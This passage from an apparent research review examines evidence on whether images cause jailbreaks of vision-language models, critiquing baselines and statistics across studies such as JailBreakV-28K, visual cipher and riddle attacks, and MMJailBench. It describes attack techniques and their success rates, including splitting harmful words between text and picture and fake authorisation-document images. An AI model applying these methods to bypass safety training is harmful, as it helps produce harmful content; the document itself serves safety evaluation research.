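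Their simplest case is a network whose output is w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x and w is a set of weights. A second network can store Q⁻¹φ(x) and use the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Its output is identical for every input:

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

Adding the same vector δ to both representations changes the first output by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ). If Q is a random rotation and δ is the best attack of its size on the first network, the second output is as likely to change in the opposite direction as in the same one. With 4,096 dimensions, the average size of the second change is about 1% of the first.

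Gupta and colleagues argue that images behave like δ because each VLM's projector maps them into its vector space differently. In their measurements, no two VLMs represented the same pictures similarly just after the projector. When they optimised those vectors directly instead of the picture, the attacks did transfer. They acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so the algebra illustrates the explanation but doesn't prove it.

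This design gives the clearest evidence that an image can cause a jailbreak, since changing only the pixels raised one model's ASR from 4% to 92%. The evidence applies to the model the attacker optimised against and, more weakly, to its close relatives. Newer methods aim to remove that limit. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) restrict the pixel patterns and use a looser target for the answer so that the image is less specific to one model, and they report strong transfer to others. On each of those models, the evidence that the image causes the jailbreak depends on how far the optimised image's ASR exceeds that of the starting image.

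## Attacks rerun with the image removed or replaced

Many multimodal jailbreaks use generated or typographic pictures instead of optimised pixels, so they have no starting image to serve as a control. Experimenters can still delete the picture or replace it with another. The results conflict, partly because some attacks rely on their images more than others. The outcome also depends on how the experimenters chose the text and whether it still makes sense without the picture.

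### JailBreakV-28K

The best-known evidence that the image can be irrelevant comes from JailBreakV-28K, a benchmark of 28,000 text-image pairs. In *JailBreakV*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied jailbreak methods designed for language models, such as stock templates and persuasive rewording, to 2,000 harmful requests. They tried the resulting 89,940 prompts on eight language models and kept the 5,000 that jailbroke the most models. They then paired each prompt with four images: a blank image, random noise, a natural photograph and a picture generated from the prompt's keywords.

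The other 8,000 pairs apply two attacks designed for VLMs to the original 2,000 requests. FigStep is a typographic attack, and the query-relevant attack has three versions, with pictures that show a generated scene, written words or both. Luo and colleagues tested ten open VLMs and used Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, as the judge. The averages below weight each model equally.

| Text | Image | Average ASR | Range across models |
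|---|---|---|---|
| Text jailbreak | Natural photograph | 54.3% | 26.7–73.1% |
| Text jailbreak | Generated picture | 57.6% | 30.3–76.2% |
| Text jailbreak | Noise | 56.8% | 32.0–75.2% |
| Text jailbreak | Blank | 57.3% | 27.3–76.6% |
| Query-relevant attack | Generated scene | 6.5% | 1.3–11.2% |
| Query-relevant attack | Written words | 14.9% | 5.7–27.1% |
| Query-relevant attack | Scene and words | 19.5% | 10.0–30.0% |
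| FigStep | Request as text | 11.6% | 4.9–21.6% |

For the text jailbreaks, the averages for the four kinds of image differ by at most about 3 points, and Luo and colleagues conclude that these prompts work regardless of the image. They report an overall average of 50.5%, but their figures for individual models average 56.5%. Only the higher number is consistent with the 44% they report for all 28,000 pairs.

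The averages mostly reflect one kind of prompt. The published rates imply that about 92% of the 5,000 prompts are what Luo and colleagues call templates. With these, the VLM InstructBLIP-7B had nearly the same ASR for natural photographs (25.7%) as for blank images (24.7%). With the persuasive prompts, however, its ASR was about 20 points lower for photographs (32.7%) than for blank images (52.6%). The larger InstructBLIP-13B had a similar gap (36.3% against 56.7%).

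Luo and colleagues did not test the VLMs without an image, so their results can't show the presence effect. They did send the 5,000 prompts to language models of the kind the VLMs are based on, which had an average ASR of 68.7%. The difference between this and the 57.3% for blank images doesn't isolate the effect of attaching an image, because turning a language model into a VLM usually involves further training. The language model Vicuna-7B had an ASR of 92.7%, while two VLMs based on it, LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B, had ASRs of 59.9% and 27.3% with blank images. Both VLMs received a blank image, so its presence can't by itself explain why the ASR was 33 points lower for one and 65 points lower for the other.

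### Selection by text success

Luo and colleagues kept only prompts that had already worked on language models, without any image. The benchmark therefore shows that strong text jailbreaks still work when an image is added, but it can't establish that attacks designed around images would work without them.

The 8,000 image-based pairs have no blind baseline, so they don't directly test whether the image causes the jailbreak. The query-relevant attack is a partial substitute, because its three versions use different pictures. Its average ASR ranges from 6.5% to 19.5%, a spread of 13 points, compared with about 3 points for the text jailbreaks. The accompanying question may also vary between versions, so the pictures may not account for the whole spread. Still, these figures are no reason to extend the finding about text jailbreaks to attacks that use the picture to convey part of the request.

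Luo and colleagues also conclude that text-based attacks are more effective than image-based ones. Text-based attacks average 56.5%, but only the best 6% of the text prompts were counted, while the 13.1% average for image-based attacks includes every pair. Selecting the best 6% of those pairs would have raised their average too. Llama Guard judged the responses both when Luo and colleagues selected the text prompts and when they tested the VLMs. If it tends to mistake the responses to certain prompts for harmful ones, those prompts are more likely to be selected, and the same mistakes can then inflate their ASR on the VLMs.

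Studies that did not select their text prompts in this way have found no general advantage for text. *FORCE* (2025) compares an optimised text attack with two optimised image attacks on five VLMs. The text attack did better on two, by 74% to 69% on a version of LLaVA-1.6 and by 13% to 2% on Llama 3.2 Vision. The better of the two image attacks beat it on the other three, by as much as 92% to 53% on InstructBLIP. The researchers had optimised the text on Mistral 7B, the language model inside that version of LLaVA, which probably helped the text attack on that model. In *VERA-V* (2025), a text-only attack did worse than the image-based attacks. These studies compare different attacks and are not blind baselines, so they show only that neither kind of attack is always stronger.

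JailBreakV-28K also didn't test the plain requests without jailbreaks. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later tested both the plain requests and the jailbreaks from a smaller version of the benchmark. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 41% of the plain requests and 57% of the jailbreaks, so the jailbreaks added only about 16 points. For the newer Qwen2-VL-7B, the rates were 7% and 16%. *Every Picture Tells a Dangerous Story* (2026) similarly notes that text jailbreaks are much less effective against VLMs with stronger multimodal safety training. A finding from ten open models available in early 2024 may therefore not apply to later ones.

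### Ablations that point in different directions

An ablation removes or replaces one component of a system to see how much the result changes. In *PRISM*, Zou, Ying and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that combines a composite picture with text telling the model how to use it. On Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the ASR was 92% for the full attack, 24% without the image and 28% without the text. Removing the image cut the ASR by well over half on all seven models they tested, so by the doubling criterion, most of the successes on each model needed the image.

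Replacing only part of the picture had a much smaller effect in *Towards Effective MLLM Jailbreaking Through Balanced On-Topicness and OOD-Intensity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attack had an ASR of 82.8% with relevant illustrations, 75.5% with coloured boxes and 69.9% with noise. The content effect of the illustrations is about 7 points against the boxes and 13 against the noise. The total image effect is unknown, because the text of the request stayed in the picture throughout and no condition omitted the image. Ceilings also reduced the average difference. For financial requests, the ASR was already 93.3% with noise, which left little room for the illustrations to raise it. For self-harm requests, the ASR was 33.3% with noise and 55.3% with relevant illustrations.

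*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) also supports a role for relevance. The researchers used the HADES dataset, which has five generated pictures for each harmful text, and found a higher ASR when the picture was closer in meaning to the text. Keeping the text the same rules out differences in wording as the cause, but pictures that match a harmful request more closely may also look more harmful, so either property could explain the effect.

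CAMO, an attack that divides the sensitive words of a request between the text and the picture, gave the opposite result. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Obfuscation for Jailbreak Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, also tested a version with all the clues in the text and no picture. Across eight categories of harmful request, the average ASR on GPT-4o-mini was 59.6% for the original attack and 44.6% for the text-only version. The bare request never succeeded, so the attack's wording alone was enough for a large share of its success. The picture added between 3 points, for hacking requests, and 30, for requests about killing someone, though some of that variation may be due to chance because each category had only about 30 requests. The paper also gives an example of a successful attack on DeepSeek-R1, a language model without vision.

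In another test, Jiang and colleagues kept the clues in the picture but changed the background. On GPT-4.1-nano, the average ASR across four categories was 56% with a relevant scene, 51% with a plain background and 65% with an unrelated scene. They interpret parts of this result as evidence that a relevant scene helps, but the unrelated scene had the highest average. The gap was largest for drugs, where attacks with the unrelated scene succeeded about twice as often as those with the relevant one (67.7% against 35.5%, a difference of ten out of about 31 requests). The plain-background images can't serve as a blank-image baseline because they still contained the clues the model needed to reconstruct the request.

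Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not systematically measured the role of the visual input, and that its value is unclear when the text alone is enough. Cui and colleagues, whose optimised images were discussed earlier, similarly note that text alone could still produce harmful responses, although removing the image gave the lowest average ASR in their ablation. Without the image, the ASR ranged from 7.6% to 92.1% across models on one test set and from 0.4% to 91.2% on the other. On each set, one model complied with the text more than 90% of the time, so the image could add fewer than 10 points to its ASR. There was ample room for an image effect on most of the other models. An average over these models would hide that the same attack can work almost entirely through text on one model and depend heavily on the image on another.

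### When removing the image breaks the prompt

A low ASR without the image can result from a broken prompt rather than a safe model, such as when the output is just a request for the missing image. PRISM is susceptible to this problem because its text directs the model to particular regions of the image.

The fall in attack success rate (ASR) from 92% to 24% shows that this version of PRISM needs its image, but not that Llama-3.2-11B-Vision can recognise and refuse the dangerous part of the text. The 28% ASR without the text is limited in the same way, because a picture without instructions may leave the model with no task. Zou and colleagues report only the ASR for these conditions, which doesn't distinguish refusals from confused responses.

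Suppose two models each have an ASR of 24% without the image. The first refuses 70 of 100 requests and gives 6 useless answers. The second refuses 5 and asks for the missing image 71 times. Only the first model's safety training stopped most of the attacks. The second might comply if the attacker edits the text to make sense without an image. Reporting the refusal rate along with the ASR would show this difference, as long as the judge doesn't count "I can't see an image" as a refusal.

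As another check, the experimenter could replace the harmful request with a harmless one, such as a request for instructions for repairing a bicycle, divide it between picture and text in the same way, and then remove the picture. If the model can't complete the harmless task either, the prompt is broken. If it completes the harmless task but declines the harmful one, safety training is the more likely explanation.

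The way researchers develop an attack can also exaggerate its dependence on the image. Zou and colleagues searched for effective wording with the picture present and did not search again after removing it. Their text-only condition therefore tests wording chosen for use with a picture, whereas an attacker without one would choose different wording. Luo and colleagues did the reverse in JailBreakV-28K, choosing prompts for their success without an image. Both results may hold for the prompts tested, but neither establishes how important images are to jailbreaks in general.

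A fairer comparison would search separately for the best wording with the image and the best wording without it, using the same number of attempts for each. Both would then be tested on new requests. This would measure how much access to images helps an attacker, but it would no longer isolate the effect of the image within a fixed attack, because the text would differ between conditions.

Instructions that refer to the picture's contents still don't make sense with a blank image, and the model may simply reply that the picture is empty. An unrelated picture can cause a similar problem if the text mentions objects that aren't in it. Li and colleagues mostly avoided this by changing only the illustrations and keeping the written request and layout the same. Their prompt made sense in every condition, but they tested only a small part of what the picture contributed.

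Another solution is to rewrite the instructions and put the picture's information into words. *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for an attack that displays several written questions as pictures. The text version puts the questions in the prompt, with matching instructions and a single white pixel as a placeholder image. The paper reports that the attack success rate on Qwen3-VL models was significantly higher when the questions appeared as pictures. A missing task can't explain that difference, because the model received all the questions in both versions. However, the attack consistently failed when the picture showed the original request as one undivided question, so presenting text as a picture was not enough by itself.

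### Safety benchmarks that do not require vision

If the text of a benchmark already reveals the harm, a model can score well without understanding the pictures. Hu and colleagues call this visual safety information leakage. They asked a safety classifier to label image-text pairs from four datasets, first with the image and then without it. In each dataset, it labelled fewer than 1% of pairs harmful with the image but not without it. A classifier that made little use of images would produce the same result, but their training experiment provides separate evidence. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to refuse harmful requests using only text examples, and it then responded safely more than 95% of the time on average on each of three widely used multimodal sets. On the jailbreak part of JailBreakV-28K, its rate was 93.2%, compared with 66.1% after the same kind of training with image-text pairs. The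 text-trained model kept roughly its original score on MMStar, a test of general ability, so it had not become safe merely by losing the ability to answer. Image-text training did better on VLSBench, about 2,200 pairs that Hu and colleagues designed so that the text looks harmless and the danger is apparent only with the picture. It brought the same model to a safety rate of 21 to 27% there, compared with about 14% for text-only training. A high score on the older sets is therefore good evidence that a model refuses harmful text, but weak evidence that it can recognise a danger shown only in a picture.

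## The same attack written out in words

An attack image may succeed because it supplies content that the rest of the attack lacks, or because the model refuses less often when content arrives as an image. A matched text version, which puts the image's information into words, can help distinguish between these explanations.

Suppose an attack succeeds 5% of the time with a blank image and 60% with its picture. If it succeeds 58% of the time with the same information written as text, the picture only delivered the information, and the model's refusals are just as weak against the written form. If the text version succeeds 8% of the time, the model mostly refuses the written form of a request it usually accepts with the picture. The text version can also succeed more often than the picture, which may only mean that the model reads words more reliably.

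### Four attacks on six models

*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) compares four visual attacks with textual counterparts. The visual cipher writes the request in symbols and supplies a key, while its counterpart uses nonsense words and a typed key. Object replacement puts a harmless object where a scene implies a dangerous one, and text replacement does the same with a word shown in a picture, such as a book title. The textual counterpart to both is a set of sentences in which a harmless word stands in for a harmful one. The analogy riddle makes the model infer a concept from a series of comparisons, which are drawn in the visual version and described in the textual one.

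The requests came from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The cipher and riddle tests used 159 of them. Three judge models labelled each response as a refusal, a misunderstanding, partial help or full help, and only full help counted as a success. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded at least once in five attempts, taken from Azulay and colleagues' project page.

| Model | Cipher: text | Cipher: image | Replacement: text | Object image | Word image | Riddle: text | Riddle: image |
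|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7% | 40.9% | 8.1% | 4.1% | 12.9% | 39.6% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 97.5% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 32.8% | 67.9% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1% | 14.5% | 19.0% | 45.6% | 48.6% | 17.0% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 8.2% | 16.9% | 11.5% | 14.4% | 24.5% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8% | 86.2% | 29.5% | 35.6% | 51.5% | 51.6% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9% | 87.4% | 39.0% | 41.1% | 58.1% | 62.3% | 38.4% |

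The cipher on Claude Haiku 4.5 is the clearest case of an attack working better as an image than as text. Its success rates correspond to 65 successes with the image and 17 with the text, so by Tian and Pearl's lower bound, at least 48 of the 65 depended on the image. The effect varied by subject. For cybercrime, the image succeeded on 24 of 33 requests and the text on 2, which is almost half of the overall difference. For misinformation, each succeeded on 9 of 27.

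After five attempts, the text cipher worked about as well as the visual one on Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B. For Gemini 3 Flash, this is partly a ceiling effect. With a single attempt, the image had a success rate of 90.6% and the text 74.8%, a gap of about 16 points, compared with about 11 points on Haiku (15.1% against 4.4%). Five attempts halved the gap on Gemini 3 Flash and nearly tripled it on Haiku. On Qwen3-VL-235B, the text did better than the image with a single attempt, 70.4% to 62.9%.

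The same model can respond differently to different attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro was equally resistant to both ciphers, but both kinds of replacement image had more than twice the ASR of their text counterparts. The text version of the analogy riddles succeeded more often on all six models, by about 11 to 26 points. The riddle rates are the same for one and five attempts because, for this attack, Azulay and colleagues tried every combination of several candidate riddles and counted a request as jailbroken if any combination worked.

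Azulay and colleagues conclude from these results that safety training on text does not automatically extend to harmful intent conveyed visually. The results for the Haiku cipher and the Gemini 3.1 Pro replacements support this conclusion. The riddle results appear to contradict it, unless the models failed to understand the pictures.

### A model that cannot read the picture looks safe

An ASR alone can't distinguish a refusal from a misread picture, but the four labels can. These are shares of all responses, not of requests:

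| Attack and model | Form | Refused | Misunderstood | Partial help | Full help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Text | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| | Image | 45.8% | 37.2% | 3.5% | 13.5% |
| Cipher, Qwen3-VL-32B | Text | 33.0% | 2.0% | 5.5% | 59.5% |
| | Image | 20.3% | 12.8% | 5.3% | 61.6% |
| Riddle, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Text | 37.9% | 37.1% | 2.8% | 22.2% |
| | Image | 25.8% | 67.8% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
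| Riddle, Qwen3-VL-235B | Text | 27.1% | 38.1% | 1.0% | 33.8% |
| | Image | 12.4% | 70.4% | 0.5% | 16.7% |

In all four pairs, the model refused less often when the content came as an image, even where the image had the lower ASR. The riddle pictures failed because the models misunderstood about 70% of them. On Qwen3-VL-32B, the image and text ciphers had almost the same ASR because a rise in misunderstandings offset most of the image cipher's 13-point fall in refusals. Haiku refused the image cipher 49 points less often than the text cipher, but a rise in misunderstandings offset about three quarters of that fall.

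Azulay and colleagues found the same pattern for riddles when they kept only the most compliant outcome for each request. Haiku's misunderstanding rate rose from 25.0% with text to 60.0% with images. The rate also rose by 29.7 points on Qwen3-VL-32B, 25.9 on Qwen3-VL-235B and 14.1 on GPT-5.2. They add that a model with better visual reasoning might be more vulnerable to these images, so a low ASR today is weak evidence of safety.

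According to the conference's lay summary of *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Haiku, the model in the cipher example, refused the text version 89% of the time. That number is actually 100% minus the ASR. It is close to the real refusal rate for the text cipher, because Haiku refused nearly every time it failed to help. For the visual cipher, the same subtraction would give a refusal rate of 59%, but only 45.8% of the responses were refusals.

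Leaving out responses in which the model misunderstood the prompt gives a rough correction. Haiku then gave full help in 4% of the remaining responses to the text cipher and 21% of those to the visual cipher, so the gap grows. For the riddles, Qwen3-VL-235B gave full help in 55% of the remaining responses to text and 56% of those to images, so the apparent advantage of text disappears. On Haiku, text riddles still do better than image riddles, by 35% to 17%. Misunderstanding therefore explains the riddle result fully on Qwen3-VL-235B but only partly on Haiku.

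The correction depends on a label that the judges found difficult. The judges all agreed on 84.3% of responses, and their most common disagreement was between misunderstanding and full help. When there was no majority, the response received the lowest label, with misunderstanding ranked below both kinds of help. This rule probably lowered the measured ASR more for images, since the models misunderstood them more often.

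A separate test of comprehension would avoid relying on the response to the attack. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) asked models a harmless question about what each input contained, then calculated ASR and refusal rates only for the inputs the model had understood. It tested 11 models that accept text, images, video and audio. On ten of them, this conditional ASR was higher for inputs that paired text with another medium than for inputs in a single medium. Misunderstanding can't easily explain that difference, but the comparison isn't with text alone, because the single-medium average also included images, video and audio.

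This method can still create a new imbalance. If a model understands 95 of 100 requests as text but only 40 as images, the 40 may be the simplest or the most openly harmful. The two conditional rates would then describe different requests. Comparing only the requests that the model understood in both forms would solve this but leave a smaller sample.

### Two comparisons with a placeholder image

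Azulay and colleagues' text versions contained no image, so their gaps include any presence effect. Two other studies kept an image in the text condition. One is the comparison in *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* between questions shown as pictures and the same questions typed beside a white pixel. For this attack, called Text-DJ, Chen and colleagues report these rates on 750 harmful requests:

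| Model | Text with placeholder | Questions as pictures | Pictures, harmful questions last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 20.1% | 48.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.6% | 52.7% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 20.3% | 57.6% | 56.0% |

The pictures more than doubled the ASR on every model. But the text version also put the harmful questions at the end, while the original attack put them among the harmless ones. In the last column, where the order is mostly matched, the gap is still about 20 points on the smallest model and 36 to 39 on the others, so order explains little of it. The random colours of the lettering also explain little, since the pictures still reached between 42% and 55% with plain red letters on white. However, the one-pixel placeholder did not match the size of the twelve-panel picture.

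An older control gave a more mixed result. *Visual-RolePlay* (2024) tested an attack that asks the model to play a character shown in a picture, and compared it with a version that described the character in text and used a blank image. On one set of requests, the picture raised the ASR from 2.5% to 29.5% on Qwen-VL-Chat and from 24.8% to 38.0% on LLaVA-1.6, but added less than one percentage point on OmniLMM and InternVL. On HarmBench, the picture added 20 points on Qwen-VL-Chat and 11 on Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, but on InternVL the text version had the higher ASR, at 37.5% compared with 34.4%.

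With a blank image, InternVL's ASR rose from 8.3% for the bare request to 27.5% when the text described the character, and the picture raised it only to 28.3%. This suggests that character images are not crucial for that model, although *Visual-RolePlay* treats the overall advantage as proof that they are. The picture also contained the harmful request, so even the large gap on Qwen-VL-Chat may come from moving the request out of the text rather than from the character's portrait.

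### How equal the two versions can be

A text version is more explicit than its picture, can take up a different number of tokens, and puts the content in an order that a scene does not have. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) note in *SEAM* that comparisons between text and images usually also differ in the task or the amount of information. They used problems that have both a standard written notation and a standard visual one, and found that 21 VLMs often did worse with the visual form. A model may therefore use the same information less well when it is in a picture, whether or not the request is harmful.

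Generated scenes are particularly hard to match with text. Pan and colleagues used two models to check whether images conveyed the intended harmful phrase, and 80.6% passed on the first try. In the failures, an object was missing, the picture showed something related but wrong, or an abstract idea was ambiguous. Azulay and colleagues made their riddle pictures from written descriptions, so an error by the image generator would affect only the visual version. They also used a single text baseline for their replacement attacks, and it is a loose match. On Gemini 3 Flash, that text beats the object images by 7 points and the word images by 26, so at least one of those gaps must reflect more than the change from text to image.

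The typed and visual versions of an attack match most closely when the image displays the words. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026) showed three open models whole harmful instructions as images, and the ASR averaged 11.6 points higher than with the typed instructions alone. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) compared harmful text with harmful images on 100 requests, after adding a safety instruction to the prompt. With images, the ASR rose from 0% to 51.5% on LLaVA-CoT, from 25.3% to 39.2% on R1-OneVision and from 2.0% to 21.0% on MiMo-VL. MMJailBench also compares typed and displayed instructions, as part of a larger design. Displayed words still have a font, size and layout, but their meaning is much less likely to differ from the typed text than a scene's is.

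Comparisons without matched content can easily show the opposite, with text attacks succeeding more often than image attacks. In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), the average ASR was 47.2% when the text carried the harm and 32.3% when the image did. But the harm was explicit in the text and often only hinted at in the images, so the difference is weak evidence of how well the models guard against each form. Safety researchers could borrow a stricter design from *TokenSwap* (2026), a benchmark of ordinary task performance that replaces single words with matching pictures and leaves the surrounding text unchanged.

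Imperfect matching limits some conclusions more than others. A gap of two or three points, like the one between the ciphers on GPT-5.2, could easily come from small differences between the versions or from chance. When the text does better, the picture may just be harder to read. Rates can be equal even when refusals fall, as happened with the ciphers on Qwen3-VL-32B. A large advantage for the picture is the most informative result, because misreading the picture would normally make the gap smaller.

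The Haiku cipher gap is of this kind, and its two versions share the same instructions, decoys and division into words. However, the text was also much easier to decode, since Haiku misunderstood only 0.6% of the text ciphers, and a harder puzzle might weaken refusals whether it is text or an image. Azulay and colleagues did not test a text cipher that Haiku misreads as often as the symbols. If such a cipher also cut refusals from 95% to about 46%, the difficulty of decoding would explain the drop, and the picture would be only one way to cause it.

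## Experiments that cross every text with every image

Most ablations change one part of an attack and keep the rest, so each result applies only to the wording or picture that stayed in place. A factorial design tests every text with every image. Three texts and four images give twelve conditions, and every image appears with the same three texts. If one image then has a higher average ASR than another, the wording can't be the reason. Statisticians call this difference a main effect. The design can also reveal interactions if researchers report the ASR for each combination as well as the averages.

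Two studies from August 2026 use this design with different kinds of text. MMJailBench puts each harmful goal into several jailbreak wordings and measures the attack success rate (ASR). ViSafe-Eval compares refusal rates for bare requests and harmless questions.

### How MMJailBench combines its parts

Wang and colleagues started with 272 harmful goals in nine areas, including cybercrime, fraud and unlicensed medical advice. They combined each goal with six framings, five kinds of picture and two ways of delivering the instruction:

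272 × 6 × 5 × 2 = 16,320 cases

The framings present the goal as academic analysis, a role for the model, a story, computer code, a structure to complete or a discussion with a safety rationale. The pictures, which image generators made for each goal, show a dangerous context, a work scenario, a professional role, an identity credential or an authorisation document. The instruction is typed or displayed as text in an image. Running all the cases on 16 models produced 261,120 responses. Average attack success rates ranged from 2.17% for GPT-5 to 78.38% for GLM-4.6V, from the Chinese company Zhipu.

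Each new factor in a factorial design multiplies the number of cases, so Wang and colleagues also offer a sample of 1,500 cases with the same mix of goals, framings and pictures. ASRs on the sample differed from those on the full set by 0.79 points on average and 3.53 at most. The sample is accurate enough to rank most models, but too coarse to detect an image effect of one or two points.

All six framings are jailbreak wordings, and the design has no bare request. Its no-image condition is therefore a text-only baseline that uses the attack text. Comparing the image conditions with this baseline can show what an image adds to the attack text, but not what it would add to a bare request.

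### Nine image conditions

For a separate test of the images, Wang and colleagues added four controls to the five kinds of picture:

| Image | ASR | Change from no image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.77% | |
| Natural scene | 35.49% | +0.72 |
| Noise | 35.53% | +0.76 |
| Blank | 36.96% | +2.19 |
| Dangerous context | 43.22% | +8.45 |
| Professional role | 43.60% | +8.83 |
| Work scenario | 44.87% | +10.10 |
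| Identity credential | 45.24% | +10.47 |
| Authorisation document | 47.73% | +12.96 |

The blank image splits the effect of the authorisation document into its two parts:

presence effect = 36.96 − 34.77 = 2.19 points

content effect = 47.73 − 36.96 = 10.77 points

Content accounts for 83% of the total. With the natural scene as the control, content would account for 12.24 points and the presence of an image for 0.72, so the conclusion holds with either control. Wang and colleagues infer that the added vulnerability comes mainly from the picture's meaning rather than its mere presence. They suggest that documents and credentials make a request look legitimate.

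The rates in the table are averages over only some of the 16 models, apparently Step3-VL-10B, Gemma 3 12B, Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wang and colleagues don't list the models behind the rates, but they discuss these four in their notes on this test, and the four-model average matches the table to two decimal places for each of the five meaningful pictures. If each model gave 3,264 responses per condition, as those notes indicate, every row represents about 13,000 responses. If those responses are treated as independent, chance alone could produce a difference of about 1.2 points between two rows. The effects of the noise image and the natural scene are smaller than that.

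The evidence that official-looking pictures are especially effective is much weaker across all 16 models than on the four in the ablation. On those four, the authorisation document beat the dangerous context by 4.5 points. Across all 16, the published rates average 46.7% for the document and 45.3% for the dangerous context, a gap of 1.4 points. The document had the highest ASR of the five pictures on eight models, including all four in the ablation. On seven others it did worse than the dangerous context, and on Gemini 3 Flash it had the lowest ASR of the five. The evidence that relevant pictures beat blank ones comes from the four ablation models.

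The effect varied even among the four models. Wang and colleagues found large gaps between meaningful pictures and controls on Step3-VL-10B and Doubao, a smaller gap on Gemma, and a relatively high ASR on Claude without any image. If the authorisation document added nothing on Claude, it must have added an average of about 17 points on the other three models to produce the four-model mean of 12.96.

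It is also unclear what "no image" means here. The count of 3,264 equals 272 goals times six framings times two forms of instruction, so it includes instructions displayed in an image, which the model can't have received without an image of some kind. For that half of the cases, "no image" presumably means that no picture accompanied the displayed text, though Wang and colleagues do not explain this. If adding a blank image made no difference to those cases, the presence effect for typed instructions alone would be about 4.4 points, twice the reported figure.

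### What the 73% figure does not prove

The ASR without an image is 34.77%, which is 73% of the rate with the authorisation document, the highest in the table. At most 73% of the document's successes would therefore have happened without it. By Tian and Pearl's limits, between 27% and 100% of the successes needed the document, and the paper reports no paired outcomes that would narrow this range.

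We also can't treat the 73% ratio as the attack text's share of the result, because some models may have helped with some of these goals when asked plainly. Without a bare request, we can't subtract those cases. The ratio also depends on comparing the baseline with the most successful picture. It would be 77% if the baseline were compared with the average of the five meaningful pictures, which is 44.9%.

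On these four models, the jailbreak wording succeeded about a third of the time without a picture, and a well-chosen picture raised that to nearly half. Because the rate did not double, these totals aren't enough to show that most of the successes with a picture needed it.

### Typed and displayed instructions

The two forms of instruction carry the same words, so this part of MMJailBench works as a matched text version. Over all 16 models, typed instructions had an ASR of 50.70% and displayed ones 40.59%. The judge separately flagged responses in which the model had failed to recognise its task, for instance by merely transcribing the picture. It flagged 0.37% of responses to typed instructions and 4.14% of responses to displayed ones. Leaving these out raises the rates to 50.89% and 42.34%:

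40.59 ÷ (1 − 0.0414) = 42.34

The gap shrinks from 10.1 points to 8.6, so outright misreading explains only a small part of it. Partial misreading might explain more, because a model that misses a detail in the displayed text could give a vague answer that neither counts as a success nor triggers the flag.

Typed instructions had the higher average in all 18 subcategories of harm, by between 5.8 and 12.5 points. The gap was far less consistent across models. It was 50.5 points on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, 34.6 on Kimi K2.5 and 34.3 on Gemini 3 Flash. These three models account for almost three quarters of the net difference, which averages only about 3 points on the other 13. Wang and colleagues report the size of each model's gap but not its direction. The sizes average 13.3 points but the net difference is 10.1, so displayed instructions must have had the higher average on at least two models,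 by a combined total of about 25 points.

In the comparison described earlier, Lee and colleagues found the opposite on three open models, where displaying the instructions raised the ASR by 11.6 points. Besides using different models, they compared displayed instructions with typed ones that had no image, so their figure includes any presence effect. In MMJailBench, a picture accompanied both forms. The MMJailBench instructions also contain jailbreak wording, which may be less effective when a model has to read it from a picture. Neither result supports a general rule that displayed text gets past refusals more easily.

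### Ranking the factors

Wang and colleagues conclude that framing is the dominant source of variation in ASR. Averaged over the 16 models, the ASR was 64.4% for stories, 60.0% for structures to complete, 57.3% for academic analysis, 37.4% for code, 31.7% for the safety rationale and 23.0% for the model's role, a range of 41 points.

To compare factors, they calculate a range for each model, which is the ASR at the most successful level of a factor minus the ASR at the least successful. These are the averages of the published ranges:

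| Factor | Levels | Cases per level on each model | Average range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful goal | 272 | 60 | 73.2 points |
| Framing | 6 | 2,720 | 55.7 points |
| Typed or displayed instruction | 2 | 8,160 | 13.3 points |
| Meaning of the picture | 5 | 3,264 | 5.7 points |

By this measure, the harmful goal ranks first, ahead of framing, and has the larger range of the two on 14 of the 16 models. But the comparison is unfair to framing, because a range tends to grow with the number of levels, as each extra level is another chance of an unusually high or low value. For random draws from the same bell-shaped distribution, the expected range is about 1.1 standard deviations with two levels, 2.3 with five, 2.5 with six and 5.7 with 272. Dividing the average ranges by these numbers puts framing first again, at about 22 points, followed by the harmful goal at 13, the form of the instruction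 at 12 and the picture at 2.

This correction is rough because researchers choose framings rather than drawing them at random, and another choice could change the ranking. If Wang and colleagues had used only stories, structures and academic analysis, the gap between the average rates for the framings would have been 7 points, less than the 10-point gap between typed and displayed instructions. Dropping only the least successful framing would have left a gap of 33 points, so framing's larger effect doesn't depend on a single weak framing.

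The choice of levels matters even more for the picture. The ranges cover only the five meaningful pictures and leave out the blank image and the no-image condition. On the four models in the ablation, the average rates for the five pictures differ by at most 4.5 points. Including the no-image condition would raise the maximum difference to 13.0 points. The small range therefore shows that it makes little difference which relevant picture an attacker uses, but it doesn't measure the effect of using one at all. The range for the framings might well be wider too if it included the bare request. The ranking compares the choice among jailbreak wordings with the choice among relevant pictures, so it can't replace a blind baseline.

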